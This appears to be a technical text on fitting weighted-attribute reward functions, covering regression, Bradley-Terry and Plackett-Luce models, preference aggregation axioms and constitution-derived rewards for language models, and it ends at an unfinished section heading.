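Random errors in the attributes that are unrelated to the targets bias the weights towards zero. Boyd and Vandenberghe show in *Convex Optimization* that such errors raise the average squared loss by an amount that grows with the squares of the weights. Suppose the designer measures both attributes of all four agents with independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.25. The weights that minimise the average loss are then about 0.295 and 0.535. Collecting more agents with equally poor measurements would not remove this bias.

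### Attributes that overlap

Two attributes may measure nearly the same thing. In the extreme case, the designer records safety twice, in identical columns with weights w₂ and w₃. The data then determine only the sum of these weights, which should be 0.6. The weights (0.3, 0.6, 0), (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 100.6, −100) all fit equally well. The last set would be disastrous if the two measurements differed, since a gap of 0.01 between them would change the reward by about 1.

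Gradient descent from zero arrives at (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) because the slopes for the two copies are always equal. But the duplicate also raises the largest eigenvalue from 3 to about 4.7, which lowers the largest safe step to 0.42. The step of 0.5 that worked before now makes the weights diverge.

Near-duplicates are more common than exact ones, and they can do more harm because the best weights look well determined. Suppose the second measurement gives B a safety of 0.9 and agrees with the first on every other agent. Weights of 0.2 for speed, −2.2 for the first safety measurement and 3 for the second then match all four targets exactly. The 0.1 difference lets a weighted sum fit the interaction between speed and safety, which it could not do before. But the fit is worthless, because a slow agent with a safety of 1 on the first measurement and 0.5 on the second would get a reward of −0.7, which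 is worse than D's even though D is neither fast nor safe.

Ridge regression prevents this by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss:

½ Σ (w·xⁱ − Uⁱ)² + ½δ Σ wⱼ²

The solution is w = (XᵀX + δI)⁻¹XᵀU, where I is the identity matrix. The penalty adds δ to the curvature in every direction, so the minimum is always unique. With exact duplicates, splitting the weight evenly minimizes the penalty, and for δ = 0.1 the best weights are about 0.290, 0.295 and 0.295. With the near-duplicates, the same penalty changes the weights from 0.2, −2.2 and 3 to about 0.28, 0.27 and 0.35. The new weights no longer fit the utilities exactly, but they are much more plausible.

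The penalty treats attributes unequally. It depends on their units, and recording price in cents instead of dollars almost eliminates the penalty on its weight, so people usually rescale the attributes to have equal spread first. The penalty also gives more total weight to an attribute the designer has measured more than once, because two weights of 0.3 add half as much to the penalty as one weight of 0.6. In the example with δ = 0.1, safety gets a total weight of 0.590 when recorded twice and 0.572 when recorded once.

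Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty, as *Why Momentum Really Works* explains. Gradient descent moves slowly in directions of low curvature, where the fit is also most sensitive to noise. The near-duplicates give a condition number of about 2,600, so even with the best step size, the error takes about 900 updates to halve. With a step size of 0.25, the weights after 100 updates are about 0.28, 0.21 and 0.42, still close to the ridge solution and far from −2.2 and 3.

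Momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, effectively replaces the condition number with its square root. With well-chosen settings, it would cut the 900 updates to about 18 in the long run. In this example, though, the designer would only reach the absurd weights sooner.

### Other convex losses

Squaring the errors gives large ones great influence. If the designer typed 5 instead of 0.5 as B's target, the least-squares weights would be −1.2 for speed and 3.6 for safety. Rosen, Park and colleagues (2000) report that one large error typically upsets a least-squares solution, but minimising the sum of the absolute errors can often recover the correct one. For example, if a single agent has five recorded targets, four of 0.5 and one of 5, the squared loss is smallest at their mean, 1.4, and the absolute loss is smallest at their median, 0.5.

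That resistance to extreme values is dangerous when the values are real. The previous section's gamble has a 99% chance of C, which has a utility of 1, and a 1% chance of an injury with a utility of −99. If the targets are the utilities of individual runs, the squared loss is smallest at a reward of 0, which is the gamble's expected utility. The absolute loss is smallest at 1, the utility of C, so the fitted reward ignores the injury. To recover expected utilities from sampled outcomes, the designer needs the squared loss or another loss that is lowest at the mean.

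The absolute loss is convex in the weights, but it may not have a unique minimum even when the squared loss does. For the four agents, its lowest value is 0.3, which it takes at every point in the triangle with corners (0.2, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). Minimising the largest single error instead gives (0.3, 0.6) again, the only weights that keep every error within 0.1.

Boyd and Vandenberghe describe two other losses. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, which limits the influence of outliers. The second is zero for errors below a chosen width and grows linearly beyond it, which would suit a designer who can state utilities only to the nearest tenth. Any convex function of the error gives a loss that is convex in the weights, because the reward is linear in them. This includes the logistic loss that the next section uses for comparisons. The argument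 fails for rewards that multiply weights together.

### Constraints on the signs of the weights

Designers often know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. For example, more safety should never lower the reward, so its weight should be at least zero. This requirement keeps the problem convex, because if two lists of weights are both non-negative, so is every list between them. Any local minimum is still a global one, which Dattorro (2005) considers the main benefit of convex problems. The only change to gradient descent is to set any negative weight to zero after each update.

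With the near-duplicate safety measurements, the constraint gives weights of about 0.276 for speed, 0 for the first safety measurement and 0.649 for the second. It removes the absurd weight of −2.2 without requiring anyone to choose a penalty strength. However, the zero comes from a small discrepancy on one agent and is not evidence that the first measurement is useless. The constraint also doesn't correct bad data. With the mistyped target of 5 and a single safety measurement, it would give weights of 0 for speed and 3 for safety.

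Sign constraints are most useful when data are scarce, because they rule out many of the weights that would fit by chance. A later section describes their use in rewards for language models.

### Linear programming and the UTA method

A linear program minimises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear constraints. Standard solvers find its global minimum without gradients or step sizes and handle constraints easily. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that minimising the sum of absolute errors and minimising the largest error are both linear programs.

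Jacquet-Lagreze and Siskos (1982), in *Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making*, used linear programming to work from a ranking when a person can't supply utility numbers. Their method, known as UTA, fits a sum of one function per attribute. Greco, Mousseau and Slowinski (2005), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, set out how it works:

- Each function consists of straight pieces, and the unknowns are its values at the points where the pieces meet.
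- No function may fall as its attribute improves. Each is 0 at the attribute's worst level, and their values at the best levels add up to 1.
- Every case must score higher than the next one in the ranking by at least a small margin, after allowing for an upward or downward error in each score.
- The program makes the sum of these errors as small as possible.

If the smallest possible sum is above zero, no function of this kind reproduces the ranking. Greco and colleagues list four responses: accept the imperfect function, allow more straight pieces, ask the person to revise the ranking, or look among nearly optimal functions for one whose ranking is close enough.

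The designer ranks the four agents C, B, A, D, from best to worst. With one straight piece per attribute, the weights must add up to 1, and any weight on safety from just above 0.5 to just below 1 reproduces the ranking without error. A ranking contains no information about the sizes of the gaps between agents, so UTA does not reveal any problem with a weighted sum in this example.

*Comparison of applications of multicriteria UTA methods* (1996) points out that UTA has multiple solutions for the weights, which is a problem when someone uses them to rank new cases. For example, a fast agent with a safety of 0.5 would rank above B if the weight on safety were less than 2/3, and below B if it were more. Greco and colleagues address this by keeping every function that fits. They call one option surely at least as good as another if all of these functions rank it that way, and possibly so if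 at least one does. A designer could use the pairs that the functions rank differently to decide what to ask next.

Beuthe and Scannella (2001) compared the main versions of UTA on two data sets. They recommend choosing the cases to rank with a fractional factorial plan, which takes a balanced subset of all the combinations of attribute levels.

### How much the exact weights matter

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, questioned whether careful fitting is always worthwhile. He compared fitted weights with equal weights, after rescaling the attributes to have the same spread and using prior knowledge to orient each one so that higher values were better. The figures below are correlations between the predictions and the actual values, where 1 is perfect.

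| Quantity predicted | Cases | Attributes | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades at Illinois | 90 students | 10 | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 111 students | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of an ellipse | – | 3 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

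Dawes counts the Illinois grades as two studies, because students at two universities judged the same 90 people. He reports no test on new ellipses, but the best-fitting weights also reached 0.97.

Fitted weights clearly predicted better than equal weights only for the psychiatric patients, where there were 78 cases per attribute. For the Illinois students there were nine. Dawes says that it takes about 15 or 20 cases per attribute before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal ones. With fewer, much of the fit reflects chance. The Oregon study had 37 cases per attribute but used only half of the sample to fit the weights. That left about 18 cases per attribute, a number at which either method could predict better.

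Even random weights with the right signs did about as well, on average, as weights fitted to the judges' own predictions, and both usually did better than the judges. A person who scores cases one by one is inconsistent, and any fixed formula removes that inconsistency, so a reward fitted to stated utilities may be more reliable than the judgements behind it. But because random weights did about as well as fitted ones, good predictions are weak evidence that the weights are right.

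Equal weights do well because moderate changes to the weights barely alter the order of the cases. If two attributes are uncorrelated and have equal spread, the sums x₁ + 2x₂ and 2x₁ + x₂ have a correlation of 0.80, although they reverse the attributes' importance. If the attributes have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the sums rises to 0.93. Dawes notes that the result seems to hold as long as the attributes are not negatively correlated. The correlation between the sums falls to 0.5 when the attributes correlate at −0.5, and to zero when they correlate at −0.8.

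Negative correlations are typical of hard choices. Once a designer has discarded every agent that is worse than another in all respects, a faster agent is always less safe than a slower one, and the weights determine which one ranks highest. Dawes's graduate applicants and psychiatric patients had not been selected this way on all their attributes, so his results may understate how much the weights matter for an agent that searches for the highest reward.

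Correlation is also a lenient measure of fit. Across the four agents, rewards computed with equal weights have a correlation of 0.94 with the targets, compared with 0.98 for weights of 0.3 and 0.6. Yet equal weights give A and B the same reward, and the designer places B two and a half times as far above D as A. For the ellipses, equal weights reached 0.97 even though the true value was a sum of products of size, eccentricity and greyness, with no separate term for any of the three, so a weighted sum can predict very well while having the wrong form.

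## Fitting the weights to comparisons

A designer who is unsure whether agent B's utility is 0.5 or 0.6 may still be sure that B is better than agent A. The UTA method can fit a reward to such comparisons, but it starts from a single fixed ranking. The Bradley-Terry model allows for people choosing differently when they face the same pair again, and it infers the size of the gap between two options from how often people choose each one.

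### The Bradley-Terry loss

The model gives every option a positive strength, and the chance that a person chooses option i over option j is i's share of their combined strength. Lambert writes each strength as an exponential of the option's reward, which makes the chance a logistic function of the difference in rewards:

P(i over j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

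Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect the comparisons, so the designer can leave the constant out. If the reward is a weighted sum, the difference in rewards is w·d, where w lists the weights and d lists the differences in attributes. Fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on these differences, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. This approach goes back to Springall (1973).

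Let d always be the attributes of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the observed choices:

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−w·d))

Write p for σ(w·d), the probability that the model gives to the choice the person actually made. Each comparison adds −(1 − p)d to the gradient, so a gradient step moves the weights towards the attributes of the chosen option, and moves them further when p is low. The second derivatives form the matrix

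Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

The curvature along any direction v is therefore Σ p(1 − p)(v·d)². This is never negative, so the loss is convex in the weights. The curvature approaches zero as p approaches 1, whereas in least squares it does not depend on the weights.

### What noisy choices reveal

The designer's targets put B 0.3 above A, which gives B a 57% chance of winning a comparison. Conversely, if a designer chose B about 57% of the time, we would infer a gap of about 0.3. Small gaps take many comparisons to measure, and estimating this one with a standard error of 0.1 requires about 400.

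Choice frequencies can also show that a weighted sum is the wrong form. Agents C and B differ only in speed, as do A and D, so any weighted sum gives the faster agent the same chance of being preferred in both pairs. Under the designer's targets, C beats B 62% of the time and A beats D only 55% of the time. The designer would need to compare each pair about 370 times before this difference reached twice its standard error. With unlimited comparisons of all six pairs, the best weights are about 0.349 and 0.648, almost the same as the least-squares weights with a constant.

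The noise in the designer's choices sets the unit of these rewards. If the designer chose B over A 95% of the time, the fitted gap would be 3 instead of 0.3. This would be harmless if every gap grew by the same factor, but that isn't guaranteed. Someone offered either $5 or $4 will take the $5 almost every time, so the fitted gap will be huge, even though the same person's choices between lotteries would show a small one. A reward fitted to choice frequencies matches expected utilities only if the log-odds of people's choices are proportional to the differences in expected utility.

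Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that each option has a true utility, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution. If the biases are Gaussian instead, the result is the Thurstone model, which replaces the logistic curve with a very similar one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a more general probabilistic model. None of these derivations shows that people behave this way. They may, for example, judge behaviour by how far it falls short of the best available, a possibility discussed in a later section.

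### Consistent choices

Suppose the designer always prefers C to B, B to A and A to D. Like the ranking in the UTA example, these choices show only that both weights are positive and that the weight on safety is larger.

The loss has no minimum in this case. It falls from 1.24 at weights of 1 and 2 to 0.42 at weights of 2 and 4, and to about 0.0001 at weights of 10 and 20. Whenever some weights reproduce every choice, doubling them makes every choice more probable, so gradient descent increases the weights without limit. Statisticians call such data separable. The loss is still convex, but a convex function may have no minimum.

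As the weights grow, the best ratio of the safety weight to the speed weight approaches 2, the ratio that leaves the largest margin on the closest pairs for weights of a given length. Any designer with this ranking would get the same ratio, so it doesn't measure how a particular designer trades safety against speed.

A ridge penalty restores a unique minimum. The weights are 1.58 and 3.00 with a penalty strength of 0.1, and 3.11 and 5.97 with a strength of 0.01. The penalty then determines the size of the weights, so the designer should not read the fitted gaps as degrees of preference.

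The designer can learn more from consistent answers by asking finer questions. One question could compare B with a standard gamble that gives C with probability q and D otherwise. Under a weighted sum, choosing B means that w₂ > q(w₁ + w₂), so trying a few values of q narrows down the ratio of the weights. The points of indifference are the designer's targets, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for A. The first implies equal weights, but the second implies that safety weighs four times as much as speed, so the designer can detect the interaction between the attributes even if the choices have no noise.

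### Rankings of several options

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best option from the whole list, then the best of the rest, and so on. The probability of each pick is the exponential of that option's reward, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all options still available. With the designer's targets, the ranking C, B, A, D has probability 0.413 · 0.426 · 0.550, or about 9.7%, compared with 4.2% if all 24 rankings were equally likely.

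For a weighted sum, each pick adds this term to the loss:

log Σ exp(w·xʲ) − w·x

Here x is the vector for the option picked, and the sum runs over the options still available. The curvature along v is the variance of v·xʲ among those options, weighted by their chances of being picked. A variance is never negative, so this loss is convex too.

One can also split a ranking of K options into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to each, as OpenAI did for its language model InstructGPT. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that both this method and fitting the full ranking likelihood recover the true weights as the data grow, if the model is right. With enough data, the full ranking likelihood gives more precise estimates. The paper covers only short lists because people find it hard to compare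 many items, and it cites a recommendation of no more than seven.

The model also assumes that the relative chances of picking two options don't depend on what else is on the list. This assumption fails when some options are nearly identical. B has a 25% chance of coming first among the four agents. If the designer adds an exact copy of C, the model lowers that chance to 18%, but someone who regards the two copies as one option would pick B as often as before.

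### Choosing questions that narrow the weights

Shi and Knox treat each answer as a hard constraint. If a person prefers the first of two courses of behaviour, whose attributes differ by d, the true weights must satisfy w·d ≥ 0. This removes half the space of possible weights. The remaining region is always convex, because it is the overlap of the half-spaces that the answers allow.

They invent the pairs to compare, so they can choose d to make the boundary w·d = 0 pass through a central point of the remaining region. With two positive weights, only the ratio matters, and one can picture it as an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. Suppose the designer's true weights are 0.3 for speed and 0.6 for safety, an angle of about 63 degrees. The first question offers one unit of speed or one of safety. The designer picks safety, which rules out angles below 45 degrees. The second offers 2.41 units of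 speed or one of safety, and the designer picks speed. The third offers 1.50 units of speed or one of safety, and the designer picks safety. The weight on safety must then be between 1.50 and 2.41 times the weight on speed. Ten questions would narrow the possible angles to a range of less than a tenth of a degree.

With n weights, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where κ = nR/ε, R is the size of the initial region and ε is the tolerated error. For ten weights, an initial size of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, n log κ is about 69, which must be multiplied by a constant that the bound does not specify. Two algorithms achieve this rate. One uses the analytic centre, which stays far from the region's boundaries, and suits small problems. The other uses the volumetric centre, and Shi and Knox prefer it when answers are hard to obtain because it removes more of the region's volume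 per question.

The guarantee depends on answers that are consistent with the designer's true preferences. Suppose the designer mistakenly picks speed in the first question. That rules out angles above 45 degrees, and every later correct answer pushes the estimate up towards 45 degrees, where it settles on equal weights. The procedure can't detect the mistake, because either answer to each question leaves a non-empty region and so no conflict appears. Shi and Knox present this lack of conflict as an advantage. With a 5% chance of error per question, ten answers would all be right only 60% of the time. Errors become more likely as the questions get closer to indifference, although late errors do less damage. The method doesn't model noise, and Shi and Knox report no experiments testing it with real people.

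Before fitting any weights, they choose the attributes in three steps:

- The designer lists the task's objectives and asks why each matters until only fundamental ones remain. Avoiding tolls and taking fuel-efficient routes, for instance, both serve to minimise cost.
- The designer finds measurable attributes for each fundamental objective. Peak acceleration or jerk could stand in for collisions.
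- The designer draws a graph of which attributes cause which, gives each a cost of measurement, and selects the cheapest set that covers the ones that matter.

An attribute counts as covered if it is in the set or if all its direct causes are covered. Shi and Knox show that finding the cheapest set is equivalent to a standard problem about the maximum flow through a network, which computers can solve quickly.

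However, if we replace an effect with its causes, a weighted sum may no longer be able to represent that effect. For example, distance and average speed together determine a trip's duration, but duration is distance divided by speed, and no weighted sum of the two reproduces that.

### How accurate the fitted weights are

Zhu and colleagues bound the error of Bradley-Terry weights when answers are noisy. Let e be the fitted weights minus the true ones, and let M be the average of d dᵀ over n comparisons. With probability at least 1 − η,

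√(eᵀ(M + δI)e) ≤ C · √((k + log(1/η)) / (γ²n) + δB²)

Here k is the number of attributes, C is a constant and δ is any positive number. The longest attribute list has length L, the weights have length at most B, and γ = 1 / (2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB)). When δ is small, the left side is the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps of the compared pairs. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound.

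The result assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known attributes and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Widening the range of rewards by raising LB from 1 to 5 makes the first part of the bound about 30 times as large, because the size of a reward gap is hard to estimate from near-certain choices.

The bound covers only the directions in which the compared pairs differ. If the designer compares only A with D and C with B, each pair differs only in speed. The error in the gaps can then be tiny while the weight on safety is arbitrary, so a low error on the comparisons doesn't ensure that the agent will behave well. In a four-action example constructed by Zhu and colleagues, the action with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons people make.

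Their remedy is to be pessimistic about options unlike those in the data, by subtracting from each option's fitted reward an amount that grows with √((x − v)ᵀ(M + δI)⁻¹(x − v)), where v is a reference list of attributes, such as the most common one in the data. The expected shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, provided the comparisons cover the attributes that the best policy produces, even if they don't cover every policy. The same matrix can guide data collection, since the most informative pair to compare next is one whose difference the past comparisons cover poorly.

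Better coverage doesn't correct errors in the attributes. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study agents whose true state is hidden, so the designer must infer the attributes with a learned model. They split the error in the weights into a part that vanishes with more comparisons, a part from errors in the inferred attributes that more comparisons don't remove, and a bias from the penalty that stabilises the fit.

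### Ratings or comparisons

Suppose a person forms a noisy impression of each option and can either report both impressions as ratings or say only which is higher. Under the noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, comparisons give only a little less information than ratings when the options are close. Estimating a gap of 0.3 equally well takes about 24% more pairs with comparisons than with ratings. For a gap of 3, it takes nearly seven times as many pairs as with ratings, because almost every comparison gives the same answer.

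Ratings contain more direct information than comparisons about the sizes of gaps between options, but only if people use the scale evenly. A person who gives nearly everything a 7 or an 8 distorts the ratings but can still say which option is better. Comparisons are therefore more robust for learning the order of options.

Sun and colleagues argue that the order of the rewards is enough when a language model generates several answers and returns the one with the highest reward, because any increasing transformation of the true reward selects the same answer. This is right for a choice between known answers, but an agent that faces uncertain outcomes also needs the sizes of the gaps between rewards, as the umbrella example showed.

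If only the order of the rewards matters, the Bradley-Terry loss is optional. Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won or lost its comparison, without the other answer as input, and using the logarithm of the predicted odds of winning as the reward. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six base language models and two datasets. Existing reward models supplied the labels in place of human annotators, and each fitted reward was tested by using it to choose the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally did better, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Because each simulated annotator had one underlying reward and made errors according to a formula, the experiment is weak evidence about data from people who disagree.

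In the same experiments, comparing answers to different prompts worked better than comparing answers to the same prompt. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so annotators make fewer mistakes. In a simplified calculation, annotators label 67% of pairs correctly when the spread of quality is small relative to the noise in their judgments, and 84% when the variance of quality is ten times as large. Wide gaps make it easier to tell which answer is better, but Sun and colleagues' theoretical results also require pairs that are fairly close in reward, because estimates of a gap's size become unstable when one answer almost always wins.

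### Utilities fitted to a language model's choices

Researchers can also use comparisons to describe preferences that a system already has. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a Thurstone model, which gives every outcome its own mean utility μ and variance s²:

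P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(sₓ² + sᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. There are no attributes or weights, so the fit can match any ordering of the outcomes. It fails only if the choices are inconsistent, for instance if a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Such cycles occurred in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models.

Consistent choices among sure outcomes don't show how a model values gambles, so Mazeika and colleagues tested this separately. They added lotteries to the options, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and fitted a utility to each lottery from the models' choices. They then compared that utility with the average of the fitted utilities of the lottery's outcomes. The mean absolute difference between the two was smaller in more capable models. For lotteries with unstated probabilities, such as the result of an election, the correlation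 between this difference and the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was −0.68.

This test is informative because the utilities are fitted to choice frequencies, so a lottery's utility need not equal the expected utility of its outcomes. But a shrinking error is weaker evidence than equality would be, and the error can also be small because a lottery's outcomes have similar utilities. In open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility outcome just over 60% of the time, so the fitted utilities leave much of their behaviour unexplained.

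The models had to pick an option and could not say they were indifferent, which also affects what the fit can show. A model that always picked the first option would score 50% on every pair after averaging over both orders, so it would be fitted as indifferent even though it was only choosing by position.

Mazeika and colleagues then fitted the curve U = a · ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives in each country, to estimate how many lives in one country a model would trade for one in another. They report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is exp(Δb / a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. With a = 0.5, an error of 1 in Δb changes the rate by a factor of 7.4, so the direction of such a preference is better supported than its size.

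### People who disagree

Reward models usually learn from many people's pooled comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a Bradley-Terry fit to such data can rank options differently from their average utility. In its example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and only low-income students benefit from hearing about a grant. Suppose these students make up 20% of users, the grant information has utility 1 for them and 0 for everyone else, and some other content has utility 0.1 for all users. The grant information has the higher average utility, 0.2 against 0.1, but the fitted reward ranks the other content higher because 80% of users prefer it. Least squares on the users' utilities would recover the averages.

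In general, the fit ranks options by their Borda count, a voting score equal to the average chance that a random person prefers the option to another one. The theorem requires unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a separate reward for each option and a small quadratic penalty. Setting the slope of the loss to zero for option a gives

Σ p(a, b) = Σ σ(rₐ − r_b) + c · rₐ

where the sums run over the other options b, p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b, and c is a positive constant that comes from the penalty. The right side rises with rₐ, so the option that wins more comparisons must have the higher reward.

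The Borda order matches the order of average utilities if people differ only by independent noise with the same spread. When people have different values, the Borda order can depend on which other options are in the data. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, totaling 1.2. Y wins 40% against X and 100% against Z, totaling 1.4. The fit therefore puts Y first, though it would put X first without Z in the data. The majority could also put X first by claiming to prefer Z to Y. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport in this way and, as a partial remedy, propose estimating a distribution of rewards for each option, which at least shows where people disagree.

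The theorem doesn't cover weighted sums, because they can't give every option its own reward. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that this restriction can produce worse results. They assume that each person ranks the options by a personal weighted sum and that the designer fits one set of weights to everyone's rankings. The loss is a function of how far the fitted reward puts the less preferred option ahead. It must be able to fall below its value at a gap of zero, and it must be either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. The Bradley-Terry loss qualifies. For every such loss, there are cases in which the fit breaks two rules from voting theory:

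- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one option to another, the reward should rank it higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some weighted sum agrees with the majority on every pair, the reward should produce that ranking.

Both rules fail in a small example with A and D from the original four agents and two new agents, E and F. Everyone values safety a little. Sixty percent value speed ten times as much as safety, and the other 40% dislike speed just as strongly.

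| Agent | Speed | Safety | Rank for the 60% | Rank for the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.51 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.29 |
| F | 0 | 0.01 | 3 | 1 | −0.0007 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The Bradley-Terry weights are about 0.29 for speed and −0.07 for safety, so D ranks above F although everyone prefers F. The faster agent wins 60% of the comparisons whether it is one unit faster or two, so the best fit would give all those pairs equal reward gaps. The negative safety weight brings the gaps closer together by lowering E's reward, which partly offsets E's extra speed. The unanimous preference for F over D has little influence on the fit because the two differ by only 0.01. If each person instead rated the agents with their own weighted sum, least squares would recover the average weights of 2 and 1, which agree with every unanimous preference.

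The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. It also assumes fixed attributes. If each option instead has its own free reward, the Bradley-Terry fit does satisfy Pareto optimality, because an option that everyone prefers to another has the higher Borda count. Neural reward models that learn their own attributes are somewhere between these two settings.

Ge and colleagues offer a voting-based method that satisfies both rules. They also prove that no method that produces a weighted sum can guarantee Pareto optimality if it uses only the majority's preference on each pair. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives an algorithm for fitting weighted sums that breaks the two rules less often than the Bradley-Terry fit and also accepts incomplete rankings. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies the same problem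 for options that are points in a space with distances between them.

The two rules deserve different weight when the target is expected utility. Ranking D above F is a mistake on any view, since everyone is worse off with D than with F. Majority consistency is harder to defend because, in the grant example, it requires the reward to rank the other content first, even though the grant information has twice the average utility.

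## Weighted-attribute rewards for language models

The four agents' speed and safety were already numbers, but a language model produces text. A designer who wants to reward it with a weighted sum must first turn each answer into attribute scores. Designers usually give another language model, the grader, a list of written criteria and have it score the answer on each one. They then fit the weights as before, but the grader's mistakes also affect the reward.

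*From Constitutions to Control*, by Gaebler and colleagues, applies this method on an unusually large scale. Its criteria come from Claude's constitution, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave.

### From a constitution to 89 weights

Claude Opus 4.7, one of those models, turned the constitution into 329 items, each with a definition, a scoring scale, a quotation from the constitution and notes for the grader. For example, one item uses a scale from 0 to 2 to score how far a clever argument pushes an answer towards breaking one of the constitution's absolute rules.

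Gaebler and colleagues wanted each item to measure how much of a single behaviour an answer shows, which a weighted sum also requires. If one scale ran from excessively harsh feedback to excessively soft, the best feedback would lie in the middle, and no single weight can favour the middle of a scale. They therefore made harshness and softness separate items. They also split political balance into two items, one for how fully an answer argues the liberal side and one for the conservative side. On a single scale, an answer that argues both sides well would score the same as one that argues neither.

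Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, was harder to score. The first version of the item was based on signs such as praise, but praise is appropriate when the work is good. In the revised version, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer from the same model and scores how much the verdict changes.

The experiments used four kinds of prompt: political questions, harmful requests, requests for feedback on a text, and requests for job recommendations. Many of the 329 items rarely or never applied to these prompts, so Gaebler and colleagues kept only 89. They kept the items they planned to adjust and those whose scores varied enough on at least one kind of prompt. The threshold was how much scores vary for a yes-or-no item that applies to a tenth of the answers.

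A separate reward was fitted for each of three language models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model read the whole constitution and ranked the candidate answers to about 800 prompts, picking one at a time. Fitting the Plackett-Luce model from the previous section to these rankings gave the reward's weights. The same language model also scored the items and was later trained, so the weights describe that model's reading of the constitution, not anyone's stated preferences.

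Each prompt had between two and nine candidates, so 800 rankings contain about 3,200 picks, or 36 per weight. That is above Dawes's threshold of 15 to 20 cases per attribute, but picks from the same ranking share a prompt and provide less information than independent cases would. Counting each ranking as one case gives only nine cases per weight. The reward as a whole may therefore be more reliable than any one of its 89 weights.

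To check the rewards, Gaebler and colleagues compared them with five neural reward models using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rewards rank the answers identically. On the harmful requests, the rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with the neural models about as well as those models agreed with one another. The reward for GPT-OSS agreed less, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.45. Agreement was also lower on the other three kinds of prompt. The comparison tests whether the rewards are plausible, not whether they are good, since neural reward models can share the same faults.

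### What happens when the weights change

To change a model's behaviour, Gaebler and colleagues changed a few weights and used the new reward to pick the best candidate answer to each of 1,000 prompts. They then trained the model to imitate the chosen answers. For political lean, the new reward was

r′ = r + (β/2) · σ · (conservative score − liberal score)

where r is the fitted reward and σ is its standard deviation across the candidates. The factor σ deals with the arbitrary unit of the fitted reward. With β = 1, an answer that scores one point higher on the conservative item and one point lower on the liberal item gains exactly one standard deviation.

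β ranged from −3 to 3 and also took infinite values, which put political lean ahead of everything else. Another language model judged how liberal or conservative the trained models' answers were. All three models became more conservative as β rose, including on seven political topics left out of training. The resulting range was about as wide as the range across existing models from various developers, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the existing models' range.

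To increase helpfulness, they raised the weights of four items together, including "treating the user as an intelligent adult", and left the harm weights unchanged. The models' answers to harmful requests became both more helpful and more harmful. The prompts partly guaranteed this result, because the study used only requests for which the more helpful of two existing answers was also the less safe one. The experiment shows that a designer can choose a point on this trade-off by changing the weights, but not that greater helpfulness generally reduces safety.

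The two adjustments were largely independent. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but raising the helpfulness weights made some of the most conservative models more liberal, especially Gemma. General knowledge changed little. After training, Gemma usually followed instructions better, while Qwen and GPT-OSS usually followed them worse.

### Finding and limiting bias

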